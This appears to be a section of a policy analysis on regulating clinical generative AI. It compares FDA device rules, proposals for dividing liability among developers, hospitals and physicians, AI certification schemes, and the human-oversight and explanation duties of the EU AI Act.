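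Accepting weaker evidence before sale in return for monitoring afterwards moves some of the risk to patients. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously wrong advice in 0.5% of conversations. It would have a 22% chance of completing a 300-conversation test without a serious error. If it then handled 100,000 conversations a month, about 500 patients would receive seriously wrong advice before the first monthly review, and a review of 300 conversations would again have a 22% chance of missing the problem. If the FDA capped the first month at 2,000 conversations, only about ten patients would receive such advice, and the review would be just as likely to find the problem. A regulator that accepts weaker evidence before sale therefore has a good reason to limit use at first.

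### Clinical AI outside the FDA's reach

The FDA regulates devices rather than language models, and federal law excludes several kinds of health software, including administrative software, from the definition of a device. Many AI scribes and message-drafting tools probably fall outside the rules too, although Covington notes that the discussion paper does not say which functions count as devices.

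Software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as patient records and guidelines. It must advise a health professional, not a patient. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency applies these conditions. Under it, the FDA also generally does not enforce device rules against software that meets the other conditions but gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate.

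The fourth condition is awkward to apply to a black box. A language model can list the guideline and test results that support its advice, and a doctor can check them without seeing the model's parameters. But the list may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and citations often misled the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a model's advice will do so competently.

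Chatbots for patients cannot use this exemption. Whether they are devices depends largely on what the company intends them for, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment. A product can therefore influence many medical decisions without FDA review.

The FDA has authorised few generative AI devices, if any. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and finds no sign that any is generative. In September 2026, MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for medical decisions, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as a generative device.

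### Hospitals, physicians and the division of liability

Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). According to *24x7*, the American Hospital Association also asked, in an earlier consultation on AI devices, for monitoring after deployment to focus on higher-risk products.

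The case for developer responsibility is strong when the fault lies in the model. If 200 hospitals each spend $20,000 looking for the same fault, they spend $4 million on a problem the developer might find and repair for a fraction of that. The case is weaker for faults that arise inside one hospital, such as a connection that sends the model outdated laboratory results. Developers also rarely know what happened to the patient afterwards, so hospitals that want them to monitor safety will have to share outcome data.

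The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, supports FDA oversight and wants it to be risk-based, with requirements that protect patients while leaving room for innovation.

 Under a scheme of this kind, software that changes an insulin dose would face stricter requirements than software that explains a test result.

In late October the AMA published a separate framework for liability. It gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control how others build and deploy it. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*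 (Bruce, 2026). An indemnification clause obliges one party to cover the other's losses, so a vendor with enough bargaining power can use one to make a hospital or doctor pay for the vendor's mistakes.

Blame can be hard to divide when a signed note contains a false diagnosis. The developer's model generated the diagnosis, the hospital chose the product, and the physician signed the note. A court dividing the blame would consider how often the model generates false diagnoses, whether the hospital knew, and how much time the physician had to check. The court needs logs and error rates for this, not an explanation of why the model wrote the sentence. The developer and the hospital hold those records, but the patient does not.

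Liability also affects how carefully each party works. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that physicians want protection as AI makes it less clear what counts as negligence. Protecting physicians fully would give them less reason to read a draft before signing it, but holding them fully responsible would give the developer less reason to improve the draft. It would also punish physicians for missing errors that people in their position predictably miss. The AMA's division of liability avoids both extremes, provided contracts do not undo it.

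### Device makers and patients

Device makers mostly want the FDA to use the powers it already has. In the earlier consultation, industry groups argued that existing quality management rules were enough for monitoring AI devices (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, had said the same about generative AI after an FDA meeting in 2024. The American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). Lenz identifies a gap in the industry's position. Under the quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative device's performance can drift without a design change.

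The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, set out its position in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports using the two risk scales to guide how much evidence a product needs. It objects to using them to move products automatically into stricter legal categories, because companies would then design products to stay just below a boundary. It also wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when to escalate, instead of broad claims of "competency". ChatGPT Health's uneven results on strokes and asthma support that request.

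The Chamber also argues that software for patients should not automatically count as riskier, and that the FDA should consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before the patient sees it. Because reviewers can trust software too readily (automation bias), a manufacturer that wants credit for human review should have to show how many errors the reviewers catch.

According to MedTech Dive, patients who commented on the earlier consultation asked for stronger reporting after devices are sold, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting. Public reports would let a hospital learn from failures elsewhere, but they would not cover harm that nobody connects with the software.

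### Licensing AI like a physician, or inspecting it after sale

Bakul Patel, who works on digital health strategy at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose overseeing clinical AI roughly as society oversees doctors. Under their proposal, which Craven (2026) describes in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, the AI would take certification examinations, work under expert clinicians as a resident does, and then be retrained and recertified over time. Public-private partnerships would fund the work, and either the FDA or a new national board could certify systems and withdraw certification. Google develops medical AI, so it has an interest in the rules, although the proposal would also impose work on it.

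The comparison with doctors helps with the problem of testing a device that accepts unlimited inputs. Examiners test doctors on only a sample of possible cases, and they can give an AI thousands of cases after each update. But a language model's score is a poorer guide to cases outside the test than a doctor's. Examiners can reasonably take some abilities for granted in a doctor who passes, whereas a model may answer a hard question correctly and fail an easier one. A model's blind spot can also affect more patients than a doctor's, because it can appear at every hospital that uses the model on the same day. Recertification every few years would be far too slow for software that changes monthly.

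*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes a narrower addition to approval before sale, in which the FDA would inspect a device's performance in use if there were objective concerns about the consistency of its output. This would cost less than inspecting every device, but someone would first have to produce evidence for those concerns. Inconsistency is also an incomplete warning sign for generative AI, because a model can give the same wrong advice nearly every time. The FDA would need other triggers, such as a rise in errors that reviewers confirm.

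The table compares the proposals on access to data, cost and the power to stop a system. Where a proposal does not settle a point, the entry gives the likely result under current practice.

| Proposal | Who would see the data | Who would pay | Who could stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers responsible for safety (provider groups) | Developers, if hospitals share outcomes | Developers, who may raise prices | Developers everywhere; hospitals for their own use |
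| Shared liability (AMA) | The parties and the court, after an injury | Whoever is liable, or their insurer | Nobody directly, though the threat of lawsuits may persuade developers |
| Existing rules (device makers) | Manufacturers; the FDA through reports and inspections | Manufacturers | Manufacturers, or the FDA through a recall |
| Stronger reporting (patients) | The FDA, and the public if it publishes the reports | Whoever has to report | As under existing rules |
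| Certification like a physician's (Patel and Blumenthal) | Examiners and supervising clinicians | Public-private partnerships | The FDA or a national board |
| Targeted inspections (Coleman) | FDA inspectors, for devices that raise concern | The FDA and the manufacturers it inspects | As under existing rules |

The people who see the most data often can't stop a system for everyone. A hospital can switch off its own copy, but it sees only its own patients. The FDA can order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, but it depends on others to report the problem, and it has no such power over software that is not a device. A national board would also depend on others to report problems unless hospitals had to send it their results. Of these proposals, Patel and Blumenthal's does the most to connect evidence with the power to stop a system, but it also requires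 the most new organisations and money.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk AI. This category includes AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale, which covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. It also includes systems for triaging emergency patients. An AI scribe that only drafts notes will usually fall outside both groups.

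Article 14 mainly concerns developers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

Article 26 requires a hospital to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must ensure the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe using the system as instructed endangers patients, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately. For an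 AI that suggests diagnoses, a hospital would need, for example, a trained clinician on each shift who is allowed to switch it off without waiting for a manager, and a way to keep working without it.

Hospitals do not have to meet these duties yet. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the Act's start date for emergency triage systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU's existing rules for medical devices apply in the meantime. Systems already on the market by the new dates are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing the language model inside a product is such a change.

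EU member states also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt liability rules that treat software as a product, so that an injured patient need not prove that the developer was negligent. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one when the patient shows that it is likely. This reduces how much patients must prove about the software's inner workings.

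### Which duties require transparency

A hospital can meet most of the AI Act's oversight duties without understanding a model's internal computation, but some of those duties require information that only the developer has.

| Duty | Can a hospital meet it without algorithmic transparency? |
|---|---|
| Appoint trained staff with authority, follow instructions, keep logs | Yes |
| Disregard an output or stop the system | Yes, if staff can work without it |
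| Detect anomalies, suspend use and report | Mostly; outputs can reveal a fault without revealing its cause |
| Understand capacities and limitations | Only with the developer's information about testing and known weaknesses |
| Interpret an output correctly | Yes, if staff can check it against a record; no, if they need the model's actual reasons |

Interpreting an output is the hardest of these duties to define, especially when the output is advice, such as to wait until tomorrow. A nurse can judge whether the advice is sensible for the patient without knowing why the model gave it, and that may be enough for safe care. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools available, so it does not clearly require a complete explanation, which nobody can yet produce.

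Article 86 goes further, giving people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a separate right to ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. In medicine, this right covers emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. If a nurse decides who goes first and records the reasons, or if the software applies fixed rules, the hospital can give that explanation. If a language model alone orders the queue, the hospital can describe the model's input and recommendation, but cannot reliably say which facts determined the patient's place.
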